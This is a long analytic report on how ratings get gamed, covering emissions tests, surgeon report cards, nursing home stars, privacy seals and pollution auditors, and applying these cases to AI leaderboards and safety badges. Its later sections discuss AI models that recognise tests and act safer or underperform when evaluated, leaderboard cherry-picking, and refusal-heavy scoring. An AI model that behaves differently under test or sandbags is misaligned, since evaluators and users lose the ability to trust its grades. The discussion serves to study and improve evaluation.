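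Volkswagen went beyond exploiting loose rules by installing software in its diesel cars that recognised an emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. (Some AI models can also tell a test from ordinary use.) On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars with measuring equipment on board, and US regulators exposed the software in 2015. Volkswagen paid billions of dollars in penalties. Most other manufacturers had apparently not used anything so blatant, because they could get good results from the loose rules (CleanTechnica, 2016).

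The EU began introducing a stricter laboratory test in 2017, along with road tests for some pollutants. Since 2021 it has also required new cars to record their own fuel consumption. The European Commission used those records to report in 2024 that petrol and diesel cars used about a fifth more fuel than their ratings indicated. This figure isn't directly comparable with the Dutch ones, but it suggests that the reforms closed much of the gap.

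### The patients surgeons turned away

In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania published its first report card in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases wouldn't look worse. But surgeons can often see that a patient is frailer than the records show, and they can decline to operate.

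Suppose 20 of a surgeon's 100 patients are much frailer than their records indicate. Of the frail patients, 10% would die after surgery and 20% without it. Of the other 80, 2% die after surgery. If the surgeon operates on everyone, an average of 3.6 patients die. If the surgeon turns the frail patients away, the published death rate falls from 3.6% to 2%, but average deaths among all 100 patients rise to 5.6.

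*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) looked for this effect in the records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. Surgeons can choose which patients get bypass surgery but not who has a heart attack, so if report cards had led them to avoid sick patients, bypass patients would have become healthier while heart attack patients as a whole would not. This happened in New York and Pennsylvania, compared with other states. Bypass patients' hospital use in the year before surgery, a measure of how ill they were, fell by about 4% to 5%. In a survey the paper cites, 63% of heart surgeons said report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

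The study shows that the same policy can look like a success or a failure depending on which patients researchers count. Among patients who had bypass surgery, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point, much as in earlier studies that supported the report cards. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, and second heart attacks also became more common. Deaths in this sicker group rose in one version of the analysis but not in the other.

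The report cards also had benefits. Teaching hospitals treated a growing share of the sickest heart attack patients, who probably had the most to gain from a good hospital. Healthier patients had more bypass operations and slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Their data cover at most the first four years, which may not be long enough for weak surgeons to improve or stop operating. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) reports that a later study by Chen and Meinecke found that public report cards led to both better quality and patient selection.

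Dranove and colleagues suggest rating hospitals on everyone who arrives with an illness, not just those who have a particular operation. A hospital can't improve that rating by refusing to operate. A certifier could rate chat models the same way, by including what happens to patients whose difficult questions the model refuses to answer.

### Stars from the homes' own reports

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a US federal agency, has given nursing homes one to five stars since 2008. Inspectors determined the starting number, but the homes originally reported their own staffing and most of the data on quality of care. Top marks for staffing and for quality could each add a star, so a home that inspectors rated as average could end up with five.

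Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2016) report in *Five-star ratings for sub-par service* that the share of nursing homes with four or five stars overall rose from 35% in 2009 to 55% in 2013, while inspection ratings stayed the same. But CMS grades inspections on a curve within each state, so inspection ratings couldn't rise across the board, which weakens the contrast as evidence of inflated ratings.

Han and colleagues' data on 1,219 Californian nursing homes are more convincing. If homes had really improved, those that reported better care should also have done better in inspections, but the correlation between the two was only about 0.2 in the same year and slightly negative with the next year's inspection. Judging by patients' complaints, homes with the same inspection rating had about the same quality of service, whether or not their own reports had earned them extra stars. Homes also had a motive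 to inflate their reports, since those with five stars made an average profit of $16.88 per patient per day, compared with $10.44 for those with three. However, Han and colleagues could identify only about 6% of the suspected homes as likely inflators.

In 2018, CMS began publishing nursing home staffing figures based on payroll records. McKnight's, a trade publication, reported that seven in ten homes had previously claimed more staff than their payrolls could confirm. Many of them may not have lied, because the old reports covered only a short period around the annual inspection, when staffing was unusually high, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019). If a home can predict when inspectors will come, its figures for that period partly measure how well it prepared for them.

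Injuries are harder to check than staffing, but some lead to a hospital bill. Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, matched these bills with reports from 13,179 nursing homes. The homes reported only 60% of the falls that put long-term residents in hospital with a major injury. Homes that reported less than half of these falls averaged 3.69 stars for quality of care, compared with 3.52 for those that reported more than 80%. But the homes that reported the least had lower ratings for inspections and staffing.

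The problem has persisted. Investigators at the US health department examined 42,864 falls for the year to June 2023, according to slides from LTCCC (2026), an advocacy group for residents. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* found that the homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report these falls. A family that chose a home for its low rate may therefore have chosen one that often failed to report falls.

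Families and doctors used the stars. One-star homes lost about 8% of their market share after the ratings appeared, and five-star homes gained more than 6%, according to a study that Han and colleagues cite. It is unclear whether residents received better care as a result. Families would probably have chosen better using the inspection rating alone, since it predicted service quality and the extra stars did not.

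### What made gaming cheap

Gaming was easiest when producers controlled something the testers relied on. Manufacturers prepared the cars for the fuel test, surgeons chose the patients, and nursing homes filled in the forms. The crash test was much harder to game because the only way to keep a barrier from reaching the driver's seat was to build a stronger car. That helps explain why crash ratings brought real improvements for drivers, even though passengers benefited less.

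The obvious way to fix neglect like this is to add the missing part to the test, but that worked less well where producers could still influence the result. For years, CMS published the share of nursing home residents on antipsychotic drugs, which can be dangerous when homes use them to keep people quiet. The homes reported the figures themselves and could leave out residents with schizophrenia, and some gave that diagnosis too freely. According to CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025), checking the homes' reports against insurance claims raises the national figure from 14.64% to 16.98%.

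Claims are useful because they don't depend on what the home puts in its quality report. Dutch fuel purchases and hospital bills exposed the other gaps for much the same reason. People had created those records to get paid, not to earn a rating. Such records have limits too. A fall that doesn't lead to a hospital stay leaves no hospital bill. WHCA's *CMS Updates Long Stay Antipsychotic Measure Calculation* reports that CMS had to correct its new drug measure within months because the measure had wrongly counted some residents with schizophrenia.

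Surprise tests also worked at least once. IIHS learned a lot from its 2016 crash tests because manufacturers had designed those SUVs before anyone rated the passenger's side. Once IIHS announced a rating, manufacturers could prepare for that crash too. Preparing for a crash test does little harm because it means strengthening the car, but preparing a chat model for a test may only mean training it on the questions.

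Penalties can help or make matters worse, depending on what they punish. The EU fined carmakers for poor ratings while the test was still easy to game, and the gap between ratings and road use grew. Volkswagen was penalized for deception. CMS began using payroll records before it announced that it would lower the ratings of nursing homes that went seven or more days without a registered nurse, according to KFF Health News. For a model hub or a government that wants to attach money to a badge, it is safer to improve the measurement first and add penalties afterward, as CMS did.

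Outcome data would be the hardest of these repairs to copy for AI models. A hospital bills for a broken hip whichever nursing home the patient came from, but nobody routinely records when a patient becomes ill after following a chat model's advice. The clinic using Heron could keep such a record, and several clinics could pool theirs without asking Larkfield for anything. They would need to include the patients who gave up on Heron as well as those it answered, or repeat the mistake of the surgeons' report cards.

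## How AI developers respond to scores and safety labels

AI models have improved enormously during the years that developers have competed for published scores. The scores may have contributed little to this improvement, because developers also had to win customers and outdo rivals. It is easier to test whether pursuing a particular score improves a developer's model or only raises the score than to measure how much scores have contributed overall.

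Face recognition is an encouraging case. In 2017, researchers tested systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii and found that accuracy differed greatly between demographic groups. A year later, a second audit found much smaller differences at those three companies, which researchers had publicly criticised. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, did no better than the first three had in 2017. The two audits inspired Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues to study the influence of their own rating in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). The audits covered only five companies and used the same photographs, so some of the improvement may not extend to other faces.

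### Picking the best of 27 entries

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where anyone can type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score, much as game results determine a chess player's rating. In 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 ranked second. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users found the public version lacked the ranked version's expressive, emoji-filled answers. Meta had labelled that version experimental, but many users had assumed it was the one they would get.

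In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March. Developers could see each variant's score and publish only the best. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

A developer can raise its score by entering identical copies of one model and picking the best result. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten copies will score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20. If the developer enters different variants instead, the winner will probably have won partly by luck and partly because voters prefer it.

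Singh and colleagues tested two identical copies of a Cohere model on the real leaderboard. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena, which operates the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference between the identical copies was within the margin of error. That is true, but a developer allowed to keep the higher score benefits from the error.

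The two sides also disagree about how much testing several variants raises a score. Singh and colleagues give two inconsistent figures for the simulated gain, about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 points from 20. LMArena says the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between variants, and estimates the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It says even this gain disappears as new votes come in.

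New votes remove the part of a variant's gain that came from luck, but a variant that voters prefer will keep its lead. Arena's operators said in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". It is for people who share the voters' preferences, but a clinic choosing a model to answer patients' questions may have little use for one that won votes with longer answers and emojis.

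An experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests that such gains can be narrow. They trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much with live voters. Still, we would expect this contrast between tasks if developers were training for the leaderboard.

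Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under the April 30, 2026 policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena treats a score from private testing as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. A developer that shows a model on the site before its public release must confirm in writing that the two are identical, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if they differ. These rules address lucky scores and the kind of confusion Llama 4 caused. But developers may still test several variants anonymously and withdraw them, and Arena shares the results only with the developer. Readers therefore don't know whether a score belongs to the only variant a developer tested or the best of many.

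### Test questions in the training data

A model can also score well because its training data included the test questions. Developers train models on web text, which can include published benchmarks and their answers. A model that would otherwise get 60% of the questions right will score 68% if it has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. This can happen even if nobody at the company knew that the test was in the training data.

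Outsiders can rarely correct a model's scores for overlap between its training data and the tests. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, assessed 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed this overlap for the tests it reported. Small differences between scores may also be due to chance. In a review of 445 papers on benchmarks, described in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

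Some certifiers, including MLCommons and the ARC Prize Foundation, keep their questions secret. But when a developer hosts its own model, every test prompt passes through its computers. Arena's prompts reach developers this way, and developers that test more variants receive more of them. When Singh and colleagues tested three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A certifier that sends secret questions to a hosted model must either trust the developer not to keep them or use new questions each time.

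*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares results on an updated safety test with those on the 2024 original. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 14 models scored an average of 0.06 lower on the new prompts. DeepSeek V3.2 dropped by 0.20 and Kimi K2 by 0.19, while two models improved slightly. Developers may have trained their models on the old prompts, or the new ones may be harder. To tell which, researchers would need new prompts known to be as hard as the old ones, for example because models that predate both sets score equally well on both.

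### How answers become a safety grade

A chat model's safety grade, such as the one AILuminate gives, usually depends on how many of the model's answers another AI model, the judge, labels as harmful. A developer can improve the grade by making the model safer, but the testers can also change it by choosing a different judge.

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested 13 open models with every combination of prompts and scoring methods from five safety benchmarks. All five benchmarks draw on the usage policies of major AI companies. The table shows how each method scored the same answers to prompts from one of the benchmarks, ForbiddenQuestions.

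| Scoring method | What it looks for | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any degree of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | About 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A high degree of compliance with a request that breaks the policy | About 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | About 12% |

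Overall, changing the scoring method tended to affect results more than changing the prompts, but this held for only eight of the 13 models, and the researchers call it suggestive. The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank under every method, but one model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 places. A badge that only separates very safe models from very unsafe ones could therefore be fairly reliable, while a middle grade might depend mostly on the scoring method.

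MLCommons avoids part of this problem in its AILuminate benchmark by comparing each system with a reference system. If a stricter judge found twice as many violations in both, most grades would stay the same. A system rated "Excellent" could lose that grade, because the limit for "Excellent" is fixed at 0.1%. The comparison also doesn't help if the judge is stricter with one system's style of answer than with the other's.

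A perfect score may have nothing to do with the model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00 in *AIR-BENCH Live*, but only because their providers' filters blocked every attack prompt before it reached the model. The filters protect people who use the filtered service, but a company can't tell from the score how the model would behave behind a different filter or with none.

Tests that reward refusal can also make a model less useful. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

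Extreme caution can even score better than real judgement. R-Judge is a benchmark that asks models whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Its main score combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, and gives no direct credit for recognising harmless records. If a fraction *p* of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores

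2*p* / (1 + *p*)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that this would beat five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent. The paper doesn't report any developer doing this. Averaging a model's accuracy on safe records with its accuracy on unsafe records would prevent it, because a model that always gave the same answer would get 0.5.

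### Safety scores that track capability

A safety score can also rise simply because a developer has built a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Safetywashing*. They combined each chat model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks into a single number, then calculated how closely the models' ranking on that number matched their ranking on various safety tests.

| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
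|---|---|
| ANLI (deliberately difficult text) | 0.82 |
| MT-Bench (how well a model's replies suit people's preferences) | 0.79 |
| Prompts people wrote to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
| Lack of hazardous biological knowledge | −0.88 |

On every test, a higher score means a safer model, so the negative figures mean that more capable models did worse. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study largely tracked capability. Ren and colleagues warned of "safetywashing", in which developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

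If a model makes fewer false statements about medicines because it knows more, patients are safer in that respect. But a badge for this kind of accuracy would mostly go to the most capable models, and developers could earn it with work they were going to do anyway. The same models might also know more about making a biological weapon. As models become more capable, a company's overall safety grade could therefore rise or fall, depending on which tests the certifier included.

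Desai and colleagues found a similar problem in newer data. BBQ, a widely used bias test, includes questions that the text doesn't answer, such as which of two gym-goers, a man and a woman, is strong. The correct response is that nobody can tell. A biased model may pick the man, but so may a model that reasons poorly. Models' rankings for accuracy on BBQ were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. Accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

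Safety tests with the same stated subject, such as bias, often ranked models differently. The tests may still be sound, since "bias" can refer to several unrelated faults, but a developer could choose the bias test on which its model looks best. The main findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

Other tests depend less on capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which examines what models tend to do in areas such as cybersecurity, found that models' general capability was largely unrelated to how safely they behaved. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among the most vulnerable, while Claude 4 Sonnet, another highly rated model, did much better. Certifiers can therefore find safety tests that developers won't pass just by making a model more capable.

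Safety benchmarks for AI agents can't substitute for one another. Wang and colleagues compared three of them on 18 models. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score for not completing harmful tasks, but classified only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. Refusing harmful tasks and recognizing harmless records seemed to trade off when the researchers had results for only seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across all 18. A certifier that chooses its tests after a small trial could easily be misled in the same way.

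Most safety tests also leave out long conversations. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the benchmarks it reviewed used isolated exchanges of one prompt and one response. A developer could do well on all of them and still neglect long conversations, as in the example of Larkfield's safety team.

### Predicting the label without the picture

Some benchmarks test whether a model notices that the scene in a picture makes an ordinary request dangerous. For example, a question about camera settings for photographing trains is harmless if the picture shows the photographer on a bridge, but not if it shows them on the track. In November 2026, Barrios and Barrios (2026) audited six of these "situational-safety" benchmarks in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* by asking 14 open models to judge the cases without the pictures.

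Each figure below is the chance that a model rated a randomly chosen unsafe case as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Benchmark | Best model without the picture | Median model without the picture |
|---|---|---|
| HoliSafe | 0.914 | 0.831 |
| MOSSBench and SIUO, combined | 0.760 | 0.706 |
| ASIMOV | 0.758 | 0.650 |
| MSSBench, robot tasks | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| MSSBench, chat | 0.500 | 0.500 |
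| VSCBench | 0.500 | 0.500 |

In the last two benchmarks, each safe scene has an unsafe counterpart with the same request, so a model can't tell them apart from the text alone. On HoliSafe, seven of the 14 models did better without the picture than with it. A dangerous request is a good reason to call a case unsafe, but a developer can't use a high HoliSafe score as evidence that its model can interpret images.

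The chat part of MSSBench had a different flaw. Its unsafe pictures tended to be larger than its safe ones because the two sets came from different sources. Labeling a case unsafe whenever the picture's longest side was over 640 pixels gave the right answer 82.3% of the time. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 88.4%.

The models don't seem to have used this shortcut. When Barrios and Barrios padded all the pictures to the same size, the two open models that were best at ranking the scenes did almost as well as before. On a smaller set of 88 pairs matched for size, the shortcut was right only half the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92%. The danger is greater if developers train on similar data to earn a badge, because a model could then learn the shortcut without anyone noticing.

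A model that identifies danger in the test may still not warn its users. The two models that did best at ranking the chat scenes put the unsafe scene first in at least 92% of a sample of pairs. Barrios and Barrios then gave them the same requests without instructions to consider safety. One model mentioned a risk in 55% of its answers about unsafe scenes and 45% of those about safe ones. The other mentioned one in about a quarter of its answers about each kind. A label based on the first task would have given users little information about the answers they would get.

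### Ratings of companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, scores each company out of 100 for the information it publishes about its main model, such as its training data, risks and use. Six companies appeared in all three editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
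| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of these six | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Average of all companies rated | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The rise in 2024 came seven months after the first edition. In 2023, the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024, they asked companies to report on each of the 100 points and discussed the draft scores with them. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 points during this process, which added 14.2 points to the average score. AI21 Labs, for example, released its first model card for Jurassic-2.

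Bommasani and colleagues say only that the index probably contributed to the improvement, because companies rarely explain why they change. Its influence seems fairly clear for the information that companies published in their reports to the index. They released it at that point because they were asked, though they might have released some of it later anyway. An earlier study of a similar ranking, on digital rights, also concluded that the ranking had influenced companies, based on interviews with 11 companies and 14 civil society groups.

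Companies mostly responded to the rating by disclosing information that was easy to give. For example, their scores rose considerably for explaining how they enforce their usage policies. But the share of points they earned for giving outsiders access to training data fell from 20% to 7%, perhaps because such access could expose them to lawsuits. Some companies also gained points by confirming that they didn't hire outside workers to produce training data, which is useful to know but didn't require them to treat any workers better.

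The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* updated its list of points and made several of them stricter. It also added companies such as xAI and Midjourney, which both scored 14. These additions are one reason the overall average fell by 17 points, while the average for the six companies in the table fell by 11.

Scores also depended on whether companies participated. Anthropic and Mistral had submitted reports in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information on both companies themselves. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Anthropic's by five. Meta's score fell by nearly half, even though the researchers didn't have to gather its information. Some companies had also stopped disclosing information they used to publish. AI21 Labs, whose score had risen the most in 2024, no longer disclosed the computing power,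 energy use or carbon emissions of its training.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that scores depend mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while several of the largest developers scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, publishing the ranking may deter them from disclosing very little without encouraging them to do more.

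The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades companies' safety practices from A to F. Between December 2024 and July 2025, Anthropic rose from C to C+, OpenAI from D+ to C, and Meta from F to D, while the Chinese company Zhipu fell from D to F. A panel of experts awards the grades, and the institute changed the list of indicators between the two editions. Companies were also revising their safety policies in response to governments and to newer models. Without a comparable group of ungraded companies, nobody can say how much of the change was due to the index.

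### Levels that require expensive safeguards

Developers must adopt stronger safeguards if a model is graded at a high capability level, so a developer that grades its own model saves money when the grade is low. The grade can depend on decisions that look like technical details.

Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 hacking tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30, and expensive safeguards become compulsory at 50%. The model scores 40% if the laboratory counts refusals as failures, 57% if it leaves them out, and 70% if it counts them as successes. All three methods are defensible for some purpose, but only the first avoids the safeguards.

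OpenAI used the most cautious method to measure what GPT-6 Astra could do, counting refusals as successes, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026). This made a high reading more likely, even though a high reading had serious drawbacks. Lena objects that the system card does not identify this as a judgement about whether overestimating or underestimating the model is worse, and that nothing obliged OpenAI to do so. She wants regulators to publish a list of such decisions so that every developer has to explain how it made them.

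Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for how much AI is speeding up AI progress. In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research.

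On November 10, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects enough acceleration, and Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The filing doesn't show why the August report's estimate was too low. Acceleration is hard to measure, and an honest estimate can be wrong in either direction. Readers of the August report couldn't have found the error, because METR needed internal data to find it. They can't fully check METR's estimate either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster.

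### Models that recognise a test

AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test. Newer models increasingly do this. Anthropic reported in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model sometimes said it thought it was being tested.

If a model can tell when it is being tested, its safety grade could be almost meaningless. Suppose a chat model gives harmful responses to 5% of dangerous prompts when it thinks the user is a real person, and to none when it suspects a test. If it recognises 99% of the 12,000 prompts in an official AILuminate test, it will treat only 120 as real and give about six harmful responses. Fewer than 12 is enough for "Excellent", even though the same model could give harmful responses to 5% of dangerous prompts in ordinary use.

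A model can recognise the style of a test without having seen the questions, so keeping prompts secret doesn't solve this problem. Surprise retests don't either if the new questions look like the old ones. Measured capability levels could also be too low, because a model that suspected a test of dangerous abilities might do worse than it could.

Testers can look for signs of suspicion in a model's written reasoning, but that reasoning may not include everything that affects the model's answer. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI released Astra even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and treated the model's underlying alignment (its tendency to behave as intended) as the main safeguard.

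Openness badges avoid the problem because they don't depend on how a model behaves. For safety, a certifier could compare test results with a sample of real conversations, if the developer and its users allowed it. The clinic could do this on a small scale by having a nurse review some of Heron's answers to patients each month. If harmful answers were much more common in this sample than on similar questions in the official test, the clinic would know not to rely on the grade, even if nobody could tell whether Heron had recognised the test.

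## Who awards the badge, who pays and how it is withdrawn

A certifier with a good test must still be willing to fail a paying customer. Supporters and critics agree that a badge is only as reliable as the checking behind it, but they disagree about whether anyone can arrange sound checking for AI, since the companies that want badges usually pay for them and can often choose who awards them.

Suppose a developer called Larkfield pays a certifier 50,000 a year to assess its chat model, Heron. If the certifier fails Heron, it loses that income, and Larkfield can try a more lenient rival. If it passes Heron when it shouldn't, it keeps the fee but may lose its reputation years later. A certifier may therefore be less strict if it needs the fee this year than if it expects to be in business for decades.

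### Why a certifier may reveal little

An honest certifier can profit from disclosing little. Lizzeri (1999) showed in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* that, in a range of markets, a certifier without competitors profits most by revealing only whether quality meets a minimal standard. It can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

An extreme example shows why. Suppose the quality of models is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay what they expect a model to be worth. The certifier gives a certificate to every developer that pays and reveals nothing else. Buyers assume that a developer without a certificate has the worst possible model, worth 0. Certified models are worth 50 on average, so the certifier can charge 49 and every developer will pay, because keeping 1 is better than getting nothing. If the certifier published exact scores instead, its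 most profitable fee would be 25. Only developers with models in the top half would pay, and the certifier's income would fall from 49 to 12.5 per developer in the market.

The example depends on buyers assuming the worst about uncertified models, which Pfeuffer's participants did not do. If buyers treat a model without a badge as average, no developer will pay for a badge that reveals nothing, so the certifier has to reveal something. The example also assumes that quality is fixed. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out that when sellers can choose how good to make their products, a certifier has to reveal information to give them a reason to invest. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) found that a certifier raises quality in such a market, but not to the level it would reach if buyers had full information.

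Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. In Lizzeri's model, certifiers compete on what they promise to reveal, and then keep the promise. Many organisations offer AI badges, and if they can skew their results, a developer may shop around for the one most likely to give it a badge.

### The TRUSTe seal

TRUSTe awarded a privacy seal that websites, including Microsoft's and eBay's, displayed to reassure visitors. In 1999, the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy. TRUSTe charged sites up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on the sites' own assessments and on complaints from users.

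Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than others. The study covered about half a million of the most visited websites and used ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board included Edelman. SiteAdvisor's software gave each web form a fresh email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the sites' downloadable programs on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

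| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy sites among them | Share untrustworthy | Share among sites without the seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

A seal is informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely to have TRUSTe's seal. Complex sites can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, and TRUSTe's members still did worse.

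Sites paid for both seals, so payment alone can't explain why TRUSTe's members did worse than BBBOnLine's. BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. TRUSTe had revoked only two certifications in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints between January 2003 and the time of the study, and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Strictness seems to have mattered, although BBBOnLine's good result is based on a count of just three bad sites among its members and could be chance.

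TRUSTe's membership also seems to have become less trustworthy over time. SiteAdvisor later rated none of the 28 members from January 1998 as untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of members from January 2000 and 3.4% from January 2006. (The last figure is below 5.4% presumably because it includes members outside the half million most visited sites.) Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, but the pattern is consistent with reputable companies joining first and giving the seal a good name, and worse sites then profiting from it until users noticed.

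TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's findings, because TRUSTe could have improved every site it certified and still attracted sites that were worse to begin with. A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor measured junk mail and spyware, which TRUSTe's rules did not restrict, so some of the 50 sites may have kept every promise the seal covered. Edelman replies that users take such a seal as a general sign of good business practice. The study is therefore evidence that a narrow seal can attract less trustworthy sites, but it doesn't show that the seal made any site worse.

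Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*, reports the same result and adds that sites advertised on search engines tended to be less safe than those in the ordinary results. A model hub that sold prominent positions could have the same problem, even if it never used the word "certified".

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether better incentives would help, which we can't tell from TRUSTe's record. Since 1996, many of the state's most polluting plants have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could be barred from auditing for filing false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that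 typically cost about 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, assigned about half of 473 plants at random to a reformed system for two years. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
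- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To see how honest the ordinary audits were, the researchers had the colleges recheck some of those plants too. Ordinary auditors reported that 73% of plants emitted dust and soot from boiler chimneys at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, ordinary auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

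The reform reduced such false reports by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants in the reformed system, so the reduction did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors. But some false reporting continued. Auditors in the reformed system still put 39% of plants just inside the limit for dust and soot, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

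About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. A few plants with extreme readings in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping those readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report.

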